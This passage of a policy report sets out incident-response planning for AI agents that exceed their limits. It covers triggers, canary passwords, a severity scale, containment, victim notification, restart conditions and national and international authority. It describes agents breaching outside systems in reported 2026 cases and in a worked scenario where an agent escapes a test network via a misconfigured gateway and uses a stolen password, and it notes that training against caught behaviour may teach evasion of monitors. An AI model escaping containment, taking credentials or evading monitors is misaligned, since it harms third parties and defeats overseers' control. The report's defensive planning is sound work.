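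The scenarios should include many accidents, because a plan written only for attacks would miss a lot of failures. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Brennen (2026), of the technology investor In-Q-Tel, counted 169 media-reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95 per cent of which involved no attacker. The true share may be lower, since those incidents predate today's agents and attackers try to stay out of the news.

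### Triggers and severity

A good trigger is something staff can observe without having to explain it, such as an agent contacting an unapproved address. Deception by a model is a poor trigger because two experts can argue for days about whether a transcript shows it. The agencies suggest placing decoys, called canaries, in test environments. A canary might be a password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is a strong sign that an agent has exceeded its limits. The agencies also want developers to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Ordinary outages will sometimes set off this trigger, but nobody knows what the agents are doing while the monitor is down.

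Triggers should be more sensitive for actions that would cause less harm or disruption. A weak signal can justify pausing one test for an hour, because the pause disrupts little. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could itself hurt patients, so it should require stronger evidence or a greater danger.

Some of the most useful warnings come from outsiders, and an organisation can easily miss them. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how CISA missed one. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He tried a contractor, then a CISA platform meant for flaws in other organisations' products, and finally a journalist, who asked the agency about the keys on May 15, 2026. CISA had no playbook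 for this kind of leak and had to write one during the incident.

A response plan needs a phone number that a responder will answer even on a Friday night, so that a company can report finding the developer's AI agent in its systems. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to separate security reports from customer support and to acknowledge them within about two or three business days. That response time is reasonable for an ordinary software flaw but too slow when an agent is in another company's systems.

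Once the alarm has gone off, a severity scale determines how far the response should go. NIST, NSA and CISA expect severity to depend on what the agents did and how much they affected internal or external systems, but they have left the scoring for later. An invented scale shows how it could work:

| Level | What staff observe | Who decides | First actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to cross a limit and the control holds | On-call engineer | Save the logs and review the near miss within a week |
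| 2 | An agent crosses a limit inside the company | On-call engineer | Stop the run and page the incident lead |
| 3 | An agent reaches an outside system, or staff cannot rule this out | Incident lead | Pause all agents that use the same model and call the system's owner |
| 4 | Staff cannot stop an agent, model weights may have left the company, or lives or essential services are at risk | Chief executive | Call the government at once and stop the model wherever this is safe |

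On this scale, OpenAI's June 27 alarm would have been at least level 2, and staff would have had to stop the run. Staff should raise the level when they suspect a more serious incident, but lower it only when they have evidence that it is less serious. This will wake some executives for false alarms, but waiting for proof could give an agent more time inside someone else's network.

### Who may stop what

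Every role in the plan needs a named person and a deputy with the same powers. The plan also needs a rule for what happens when neither answers. For a test, the simplest rule is that the run stops automatically. The agencies similarly recommend a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with systems that can enforce it automatically.

Stopping a test should take less authority than restarting it. The on-call engineer usually sees the problem first and should be able to stop any test without asking permission. Engineers should also face no penalty for a false alarm, or they will hesitate next time. Restarting should require approval from someone more senior, preferably someone whose deadline does not depend on the test.

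A system that customers rely on needs more preparation. Saul (2026) advises building a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service and what could happen if they do nothing. He also advises staff to list every account, key and permission the system uses. The plan should also include backup arrangements, because leaders are more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know essential services can run without the system.

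Drills test whether all this works in practice. The agencies want them to cover recovery and reporting as well as detection and response. CISA has held one with AI companies, the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, whose objectives included examining companies' response procedures and finding weaknesses in how they share information with the government. A tabletop discussion can reveal that two people each expect the other to make a call, but not how long a practical task takes, so staff also need to rehearse tedious jobs such as replacing every key. CISA took longer than it had expected to replace its own keys because so many systems depended on them.

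### Shutting down at once or keeping the evidence

Immediately shutting down an agent limits the harm but can destroy the best record of what it was doing, because its working memory and temporary files may disappear with it. The agencies also advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure, machines that exist for one task only, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next one. This makes the problem worse, because the evidence on such a machine is lost too unless staff copy it before the machine is deleted.

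According to National Law Review, the evidence to keep includes the model's weights and saved versions, the environment it ran in, network logs, and actions that the controls rejected. The logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped and complete enough for investigators to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. People should verify the key facts, and the developer should cross-check them with models from outside the family involved in the incident. METR and Redwood could not do this fully in the Hugging Face case because they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

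Staff may also have reason to let the agent run while they watch, because they might discover where it is going, which other agents are helping it and whether it has hidden anything. But letting it run is dangerous when it can still reach other people's systems.

Staff should usually cut the agent's connections, freeze the machine, copy its memory and then end the run, in that order. If they cannot confirm within minutes that the agent is isolated, they should end the run anyway and accept the loss of evidence. Continuous logging to storage that agents cannot alter greatly reduces that loss.

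If an agent has accounts on several services, containment has to cover all of them. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's workshop discussed containing agents by their permissions, which means cancelling an agent's credentials wherever it uses them. The plan must also cover agents whose involvement hasn't been detected yet. The agencies advise developers to pause similar agents automatically and check whether they were involved.

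Poor records can also lead to overreaction. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of their systems than they need to.

Victims need records as well, and they usually don't know to save them. The TechRadar article says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, and by then the victims' logs from the day of the attack could have been gone. Developers should keep their own logs longer, but this means keeping more personal data. The National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile record-keeping duties with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

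### Telling victims and the public

Developers should notify victims first because victims can take steps that the developer cannot. TechRadar quotes the agencies as telling developers to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If an agent has stolen a password from another company, only that company or its service provider can cancel it. The agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders.

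To save time, developers should prepare a notice in advance, with spaces for the accounts and data the agent touched, when it touched them, the addresses it came from, and the logs the victim should keep. They should send it without waiting for an explanation of the agent's behaviour, which took Anthropic several weeks and one retraction to produce. In voluntary reports to the government, however, the agencies want developers to describe and explain the unsanctioned actions, because a report covering only the compromised systems would look like any other hacking report.

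The public statement is harder to time. The agencies recommend sharing details "as early as feasible" where appropriate. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it published preliminary findings to help defenders, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. An early statement warns other companies that may have the same weakness. But it may be wrong, and a detailed one could help someone repeat the attack before the affected companies make repairs. If the company says nothing, employees still talk, users notice that a service has changed, and journalists start to guess.

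The developer can reduce this conflict by giving each audience what it needs:

- **The public** needs to know what happened in outline, whether the model is still running, who is investigating and when the next update will come.
- **Victims and other defenders** need signs of the attack that they can search for in their own records.
- **Officials and independent evaluators** need most of the evidence, including the facts that do not fit the developer's explanation.
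- **People repairing the weakness** need the exact method. Hardly anyone else does until a fix is available.

A developer could abuse this arrangement by calling every embarrassing fact dangerous. The developer should therefore have to state the specific harm each omission prevents and set a date for reconsidering it. In their July guide, CISA and its allies similarly warn suppliers against fixing flaws silently or binding researchers with blanket non-disclosure agreements. Alger (2026) reported in *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* that CISA has also warned organisations against spin when their computer or industrial systems fail.

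### Conditions for restarting

Before developers restart the system, the agencies want them to rebuild from verified versions, patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. Staff should then show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. The Russian report adds that they should identify the root cause as well as fix the weakness. The agencies also ask for a written record of the decision to restart and the remaining risks.

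Replaying the old attack is a good minimum test of a monitor, because a monitor that misses it is not ready. Passing is weaker evidence of readiness, since the next agent may do something different. A supervised break-out attempt, which Anthropic has added to its procedures, partly addresses this limitation.

Incidents during training need extra care because just training the model against the behaviour the developer caught may teach it to avoid being caught. The agencies set a goal of "training-safe recovery", a repair that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Developers still have to work out how to achieve this.

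Leadership sign-off on its own is the weakest of these safeguards. The agencies call for a structured risk assessment, which may cover several runs at once, and then for senior leaders to be satisfied. But those leaders are also responsible for the launch date, and "satisfied" is a vague standard. A plan can reduce this problem by listing the conditions for sign-off before an incident, when nobody knows which product they will delay. An outside auditor can then check whether the developer has met them.

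### An agent outside its test network

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks in a closed network. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor reports that someone on a cloud server the developer does not own has used a decoy password that exists only inside the test network.

**Hour 0.** The on-call engineer knows only that the password has leaked. An agent or a thief may have taken it, or a colleague may have exposed it by accident. Since he can't rule out that an agent has reached an outside system, he treats the event as level 3. Without needing anyone's permission, he cuts off the test network, freezes its machines, pauses every other agent that uses the model and suspends the automatic deletion of logs. If this is a false alarm, the company has lost a few hours of testing. He pages the incident lead and, after ten minutes without an answer, pages the deputy,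 who responds.

**Hour 1.** The logs show an agent left through a badly configured gateway and opened an account with a cloud provider. The model was running on the developer's machines, so freezing them has stopped the agent from making new decisions, but any program it left on the rented server will continue to run. Part of the traffic record is missing, so the deputy can't be sure that no copy of the model's weights has left the company. She raises the incident to level 4 and wakes the chief executive, who orders staff to take the model offline everywhere in the company. The deputy asks the cloud provider to isolate the server without wiping it. She also sends the government's duty officer a short message that lists separately what her team has seen, what it suspects and what it does not know.

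**Hour 4.** The provider took three hours to find an employee with the authority to act, but it has now copied the server's disk and disconnected the server. Staff have also recovered the missing traffic record, which shows that far too little data left the network to include the weights, so the deputy lowers the incident to level 3. But the disk shows that a program left by the agent has logged in to a payroll company with a stolen password. The deputy decides to phone the payroll company at once, although nobody knows why the agent went there. She gives its security staff the account, times and addresses involved, and asks them to change the password and save their logs. She then updates the duty officer. The developer makes no public statement yet because the payroll company is still exposed.

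**Hour 24.** The payroll company has locked the agent out and believes it read 3,000 employee records. An outside evaluator, working directly from the developer's logs, confirms how the agent got out and finds that two other agents tried the same route and failed. Some of the developer's investigators think the agent was looking for help with its task, and others suspect a fault in its instructions, so the interim report includes both explanations. The chief executive keeps the model offline. Government officials decide to warn other developers that use the same gateway software, and the software's maker starts on a fix. The public learns that an agent escaped from a test and entered one company's systems, that the model is offline, and that an update will follow in two days.

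**Hour 72.** The fix is available, and the payroll company has corrected its count to 4,100 records. When staff replay the incident, one of the two monitors still misses it. The testing team wants to restart with the monitor that works, but the chief executive refuses because the plan requires both to pass. The developer publishes the corrected figure and gives security teams a description of the traffic to look for. For 30 days, it withholds how the agent found the weakness so that other users of the gateway can install the fix. The payroll company tells the people whose records the program read, and the deputy sets a date for the after-action review.

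Many incidents will be discovered only after the agent has stopped running. Anthropic, for example, discovered its test breaches months after they happened. In such cases, the clock should start when staff first suspect an incident. Their most urgent tasks are to warn the victims and save the oldest logs, which are due to be deleted next.

### When the weights are public

Almost every step in that example relies on the developer controlling the machines that run the model. The developer loses that control once it publishes the weights, and Neilon writes that the IAPS containment tools then have little or no effect. The developer can remove the weights from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, which may slow new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies.

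Governments have a little more leverage. Somani and colleagues recommend tracking computing resources. Cooperating cloud companies could refuse to host a large operation built on a dangerous model, but they could not stop someone from running a smaller model on their own hardware. In that case, a plan can only help the targets and give investigators ways to recognise the model's output.

Publishing weights therefore ends the developer's ability to contain the model, so the decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as a restart after an incident. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for several months, while it can still shut the model down, and use any incidents to decide whether to publish. This would delay researchers and companies that want to run the model themselves, and some dangerous uses would still appear only after release. But the developer can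 shut the model down again if a restart goes wrong, and it has no such option once the weights are published.

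## Who decides and who acts within one country?

When the developer in the escaped-agent example asked a cloud company to isolate a server, the company took three hours to find an employee with the authority to act. A national plan specifies in advance who may ask whom for what, and who may require it.

### What each actor can see, stop and order

The table covers the United States. A model host is a company that stores or runs other developers' models, such as Hugging Face. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests frontier models.

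| Actor | What it can see | What it can switch off | Whom it may lawfully order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its models' logs, transcripts and test results | Its own training runs, tests and hosted models, but not published copies | Its staff, and contractors and customers within their contracts |
| Cloud provider | Who rents each machine and how much data it sends, but usually not what a model on it is doing | Any machine or account it rents out | Customers, within its terms of service |
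| Model host | Uploads, downloads and, if it runs the model, users' requests | Downloads from its site and models on its servers | Users, within its terms of service |
| Affected firm | Its own logs, accounts and data | Stolen passwords and its own connections | Its staff and suppliers |
| Infrastructure operator, such as a hospital or power company | Faults in its service | AI tools in its own operations, if it can run without them | Its staff and suppliers |
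| Cyber agency (CISA) | Federal civilian networks, and whatever companies report | Nothing inside a private company | Federal civilian agencies |
| AI institute (CAISI) | Models that developers let it test | Nothing | Nobody outside its own staff |
| Emergency managers (FEMA and state agencies) | Physical damage and requests for help | Nothing in a developer's systems | Public staff and supplies |
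| Political leaders | What the others tell them | Nothing directly | Companies, if a statute fits the case |

The developer knows the most about an incident but has little authority over anyone else, while the political leaders with the most authority are usually the last to hear about it.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes CISA as the national coordinator in a major cyberattack, organising the civilian agencies and working with companies to defend critical infrastructure. But CISA has limited power to order action. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that CISA's emergency directives can require action within hours or days, but bind only federal civilian agencies and the companies that run systems for them. In 2024, CISA gave those agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access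 product, but it could only encourage everyone else to do the same.

CAISI cannot order anyone to act, and it sees models only because developers agree to show them. Its staff would still be valuable in an emergency because they may be the only officials who have tested the model involved. CNAS wants the government to make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. A response plan would then have to specify whether CAISI or CISA takes charge when an AI agent hacks a company, since the event would concern both.

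### Why actors prepare too little

Mengesha traces the lack of coordination to incentives. A company profits from speed and market share, while society benefits from being able to absorb a shock. A company that keeps staff on standby pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Companies also resist fixed triggers because ambiguity helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors.

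Suppose a developer, a cloud provider, a model host, a bank and a power company can each spend 10 on preparing for a joint response, say by staffing a night line and rehearsing how to isolate a machine. Each company's spending creates a benefit of 30, which all five share equally, so a company that spends 10 gets back only 6 from its own spending.

- **One prepares alone.** It spends 10 and gets back 6, so it loses 4. The other four gain 6 each for nothing.
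- **All five prepare.** Each gets 30 and spends 10, so each nets 20.
- **Four prepare and one does not.** The one that stays out gets 24 for nothing, and the other four net 14 each.

A company is always 4 better off staying out, however many others join in preparing, because it gets back only 6 from the 10 it contributes. If all five companies reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of 20. Seeing one another's plans would not help. They would need a penalty of more than 4 for staying out, or a reward of more than 4 for joining.

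Some preparations, however, are useless unless everyone does their part. Suppose each company gets 30 if all five prepare and nothing if any fails to. A company that trusts the others will prepare, since it nets 20, but one that doubts them risks losing the 10 it puts in. Preparing is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance that all four others will prepare is above one in three. If it thinks each of them is 75 per cent likely to prepare, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is about 32 per cent, and it holds back. At 80 per cent each, the chance is about 41 per cent, and it goes ahead. In this case, showing one another credible plans could be enough to get all five to prepare.

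Mengesha suggests that transparency, without legal commitment, may substantially improve coordination. This is right for tasks that require several parties to be ready at the same time, as the developer and the cloud provider must be to remove an agent from a rented server. It is not right for a shared warning system, because the system also protects companies that paid nothing towards it. Responding to an AI incident involves both kinds of preparation.

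### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. **Build a scenario library.** An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses the scenarios and specifies the harm each could cause.
2. **File if-then plans.** Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside. They use a standard, dated form.
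3. **Compare the plans.** The registry's staff look for gaps and overlaps and suggest changes.
4. **Correct them.** Drills and real incidents reveal what is wrong or missing, and the panel updates the library.

Suppose a developer plans to have a cloud provider isolate a server within 30 minutes, but under the provider's plan, night staff act only on police requests and leave everything else until morning. Each plan looks sensible alone, and the companies discover the conflict when they compare them. They agree on a password that the developer's duty officer can use at night. The first drill shows that the provider's night staff have never heard of it, so the provider trains them and files a corrected plan. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* similarly argues that the process of writing a government contingency plan matters as much as the document, because it shows people what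 they and others are able and allowed to do.

Strategic secrecy is an obvious obstacle, because companies and governments don't want rivals to learn their thresholds or weaknesses. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available and restrict the filed plans to the authority and the actors who need them. But anyone who stole the plans would know which alarms to avoid and who responds slowly. The registry could reduce this danger by collecting only what others need: what each actor will request, what it will do on request, how quickly, and who decides. Companies could then keep their detection methods private, although the authority would find it harder to judge whether their triggers were adequate.

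Empty promises are harder to prevent. A company can file an impressive plan that it has neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. He also proposes that companies post bonds, which they would lose if a declared trigger occurred and they failed to act.

The bonds might have to be large. In the first calculation, staying out saves a company 4. If it expects an incident one year in ten, it will risk losing any annual bond smaller than 40, which is four times the cost of preparing. Bonds also give companies a reason to file vague triggers, or to avoid looking closely for signs that a trigger has been met. The developer usually holds the evidence, so it could claim that its trigger had never been met. The best triggers for a bond are therefore ones outsiders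 can observe, such as a victim's call for help that goes unanswered for an hour.

Filed plans would go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, monitoring decays into periodic check-ins, and that actors may mistake a filed plan for readiness. A registry could let each plan expire after six months or whenever the developer releases a new frontier model. Its staff could also call the listed phone numbers at night without warning, which would cost almost nothing.

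Mengesha argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. The smallest useful version needs scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. A few developers and cloud companies could start this without waiting for a law. It would help those who already want to cooperate, but without bonds or rewards, it would do little about companies that prefer to let others pay.

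### Sharing, reporting and responding

A Frontier Model Forum brief of May 12, 2026 adds a third activity, information sharing, to the Forum's earlier distinction between reporting and response. Companies share information continually and in several directions, so that others can learn of a danger before it causes an incident. The brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and weak signals because too many compulsory reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report.

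In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says they led to concrete improvements, but it does not describe any.

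The incidents of 2026 raise doubts about how well the channel works. Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July, so nothing the members had told one another privately before then prompted that search. An agreement between the right companies is not enough unless it requires them to send warnings by a deadline.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

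For example, if a developer claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have to notify the agency as soon as one did, even if the agent had harmed nobody. The agency would then learn of problems earlier than under a rule based on damage. But developers write the case before deployment, and several of the 2026 breaches happened in tests, so the rule would have to cover unreleased models too.

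The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. This objection is not a reason to delay the first notice, which can leave out the cause.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily give the agency information about AI security incidents. CNAS reports that CISA drew on two 2024 tabletop exercises for the playbook. Participants in the June exercise included the FBI, NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and four allied countries sent observers. CISA's separate incident response playbooks tell federal agencies how to handle a major cyber incident, and the AI Action Plan directed officials to update them for AI.

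CNAS considers the collaboration playbook's definition of an incident too narrow. It wants one that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that endanger critical infrastructure. The October 2026 guidance defines control incidents, which would make up part of this broader category.

Voluntary sharing also depends on legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shielded information that companies gave the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, from public records requests, lawsuits and regulators. The act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. Company lawyers will be reluctant to approve frank disclosures if the protection can lapse whenever Congress misses a deadline.

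### How ready was the US government?

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether federal officials could handle three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. They found weaknesses at every stage:

- **Detection.** Developers' employees would probably see the first signs. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not a dangerous capability that staff noticed in some other way.
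- **Escalation.** A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat.
- **Response.** Officials had only recently started to consider many of the scenarios, and they would have few options once the weights had leaked.

Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to respond to an AI system escaping control by halting its development, securing its weights and assembling experts within 48 hours. They also recommended a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside the companies, an AI emergency office, regular drills, and plans that list whom to call at developers and cloud companies. Most of these measures would cost little compared with the damage that could result from ignoring a warning. The inspectors would be the most intrusive measure, but they would make the government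 less dependent on what developers choose to report.

In November 2025, CNAS still called the status quo "insufficient". Technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government relied on them to share what they knew. According to CNAS, lawyers had reportedly advised one developer not to help officials assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose it to liability and regulation.

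Lack of money was part of the problem. CAISI received only $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year, while the British institute was due to receive about $88 million for 2026. CNAS proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI, enough for 100 staff. The best-paid role in NIST's AI evaluation budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for an evaluation job. A government that cannot match those salaries may have to borrow experts from the industry during an emergency, which creates conflicts of interest.

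CNAS also recommended a working group, co-led by the president's science office and the National Security Council, to write contingency plans for AI emergencies. This would address the unclear division of responsibilities that Wasil and colleagues found a year earlier. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to report AI incidents, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that no US federal plan sets out what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

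### A crisis plan for Australia

Australia's national crisis framework assigns a lead minister, a coordinating department and a plan to each type of hazard it lists, but it does not list AI. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that officials would therefore fall back on the cyber plan. Under that plan, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

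Grundy and Sadler think it would often be a mistake to treat an AI failure as a cyber incident. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon doesn't affect any of these. Officials who treated the case as a cyber incident could put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts.

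One proposal for Australia would give AI incidents their own category and plan. Officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and AI safety experts before an incident, through networks that already connect the government with infrastructure companies. The plan would list possible actions, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a cloud company to isolate a system. For each action, it would state who can authorise it and what else would stop working. Australia's critical infrastructure law would also need to change, since it does not treat the computers that run frontier models as a distinct source of risk.

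The Medicare case of June 2026 only partly supports the argument for a separate hazard category. An agent that enters a government health portal fits the definition of a cyber incident well, so the existing plan would have put suitable people in charge. The government's problem was that OpenAI was slow to tell it, and a new category alone would not have made OpenAI faster. Biological misuse is a stronger case for a separate category, because health officials should lead the response and cyber specialists may have little to contribute.

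A country could also keep its existing plans and add an AI annex to each, with the same technical team advising whichever minister is in charge. This would avoid arguments during a crisis about whether the event is an AI incident, which may be impossible to know in the first few hours.

### Who could order a shutdown?

A US government order has already led a developer to take frontier models offline. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the letter cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

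In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity uses. The law firm knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind.

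The government lifted the order in stages. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that Lutnick first cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 approved US organisations, while the Pentagon and NSA had not yet agreed to more. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

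The government had therefore shown that it could take a hosted model offline within hours. It did so with a rule about who may use a model. Such a rule would probably have been little help against the Hugging Face attack a month later, because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* includes export controls among the most promising existing federal powers over frontier AI. Other emergency powers also have gaps:

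- **The National Emergencies Act** gives the president no new powers itself. Declaring an emergency under it activates more than 130 powers in other laws, so somebody still has to find one that fits.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president regulate international transactions, but only if the emergency comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An accident at a Californian developer would not normally qualify.
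- **The Defense Production Act** gives the president broad power over domestic industry without a declared emergency. Lawfare points out that its powers to compel companies were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit AI disputes awkwardly. Its key powers had expired by November 2025, and Congress then extended the act only through September 2026, so a plan should not count on it.

State governors have emergency powers too, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that governors will use them too readily. Many state laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let governors suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited these powers only after governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature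 extends them.

Cato wants legislatures to set limits on emergency powers over AI before an emergency happens. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings that AI had, for example, disrupted the power grid. These findings might come from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's own warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

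The June order shows why such limits are useful. It lasted 18 days, and the company had to guess at the reason. Under rules like Cato's, the government would have had to produce an independent finding and, after two weeks, win a vote.

The main objection is that authorisation could come too late to contain anything. On July 19, the serious steps on OpenAI's timeline took less than two and a half hours. METR and Redwood took four weeks to publish their independent findings on the Hugging Face attack. Cato replies that its limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. This is true of the vote and the expiry date. The requirement for findings could still cause a delay, because proving that an AI agent caused a power outage might take days, even if engineers can confirm the outage in minutes.

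The law could require more evidence for longer stop orders. A named official could order a 72-hour stop after an event that outsiders can verify, such as a company finding an agent in its systems that the developer has not stopped. Extending the order to 14 days would require an independent technical finding, and anything longer would require a vote. Where possible, the first order should cover only the test or service involved.

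Even a 72-hour order would usually arrive after the developer's on-call engineer could have acted, so it cannot replace the developer's authority to stop a run. It would matter most when the developer refuses to act, cannot be reached, or disagrees about the danger. It would also help a cloud provider that is willing to cut off a customer but fears being sued. A federal official is better placed than a governor to give the order, because the same model may be running in data centres in several states.

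## What happens when an incident crosses borders?

A federal stop order can bind an American developer, but not the foreign companies that its agents break into or rent servers from. Suppose a Californian developer's agent rents a server from an Irish company and uses it to steal patient records from a hospital in Brazil. The developer can stop the agent, and the Irish authorities can have the server isolated. Brazil, where the harm occurs, can do little except disconnect the hospital, and it depends on the developer and the Irish authorities to learn what happened.

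The government that learns of the incident first may have reasons to keep quiet. The developer may be important to the country's economy or armed forces. Disclosure could show a rival how capable an unreleased model is, or how an intelligence agency spotted the problem. It could also lead other countries to ban the company's products. In the Medicare case, a developer took 84 days to tell a friendly government, and a government with these worries could take longer.

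The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual AI governance meeting, in London in December 2025. Most of the 36 experts wanted countries to harmonise how they prevent, monitor and manage incidents. Some argued that this required common definitions, shared reporting standards and coordinated enforcement, because companies could otherwise exploit the differences between countries and some incidents might not be covered by any country's rules. Others replied that countries' risk tolerance, institutions and politics differ too much. The Future Society recommends interoperability, meaning that national systems can exchange reports without identical laws. This is a realistic compromise, but countries still have to agree on which incidents to report to one another. The experts disagreed about whether to count only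 proven harm or to include near misses.

### Eight criteria for escalation

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common test with three outcomes: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which sends information or offers help; and no action. Assessors work through the criteria in order and stop when they reach an outcome.

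| Criterion | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, no action; if this is unclear, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes no field, so every case continues |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack confirmed ability to stop its system? | Any yes: escalate |
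| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? | If so, add up the harm of the whole cluster |
| 5. Severity | Does harm in a recognised category reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two jurisdictions, or is it still spreading across a border? | Harm in two: escalate. Still spreading: escalate if containment needs foreign action or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
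| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Was a level 4 or 5 incident closely averted, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Yes to both: alert; otherwise no action |

Most existing reporting laws require a report only after harm is confirmed, a weakness the immediate triggers address. A developer can tell that its weights have been stolen, but it can't see what the thief does with them in another country.

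Under the pattern criterion, two incidents count as related if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The limit is 60 days for a shared context, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days when different models show the same behaviour, because a pattern across models takes longer to notice.

To assess permanence, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: halting the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the effects on society. At each layer, assessors estimate *D*, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that layer and the ones after it. The total damage is *C* × *N* × *D* + *R*, where *C* is the cost per affected organisation, *N* is the number of affected organisations and *R* is the cost of reaching a new normal.

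Suppose an incident costs 200 hospitals $1 million each, and *R* is $20 million. If responders cannot rule out from the first reports that everything is lost, *D* could be as high as 1 and the damage $220 million. If the hospitals later recover 90% of their data from backups, *D* falls to 0.1 and the damage falls to $40 million. Gomez and colleagues base the first decision on the highest value of *D* that fits the evidence.

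### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

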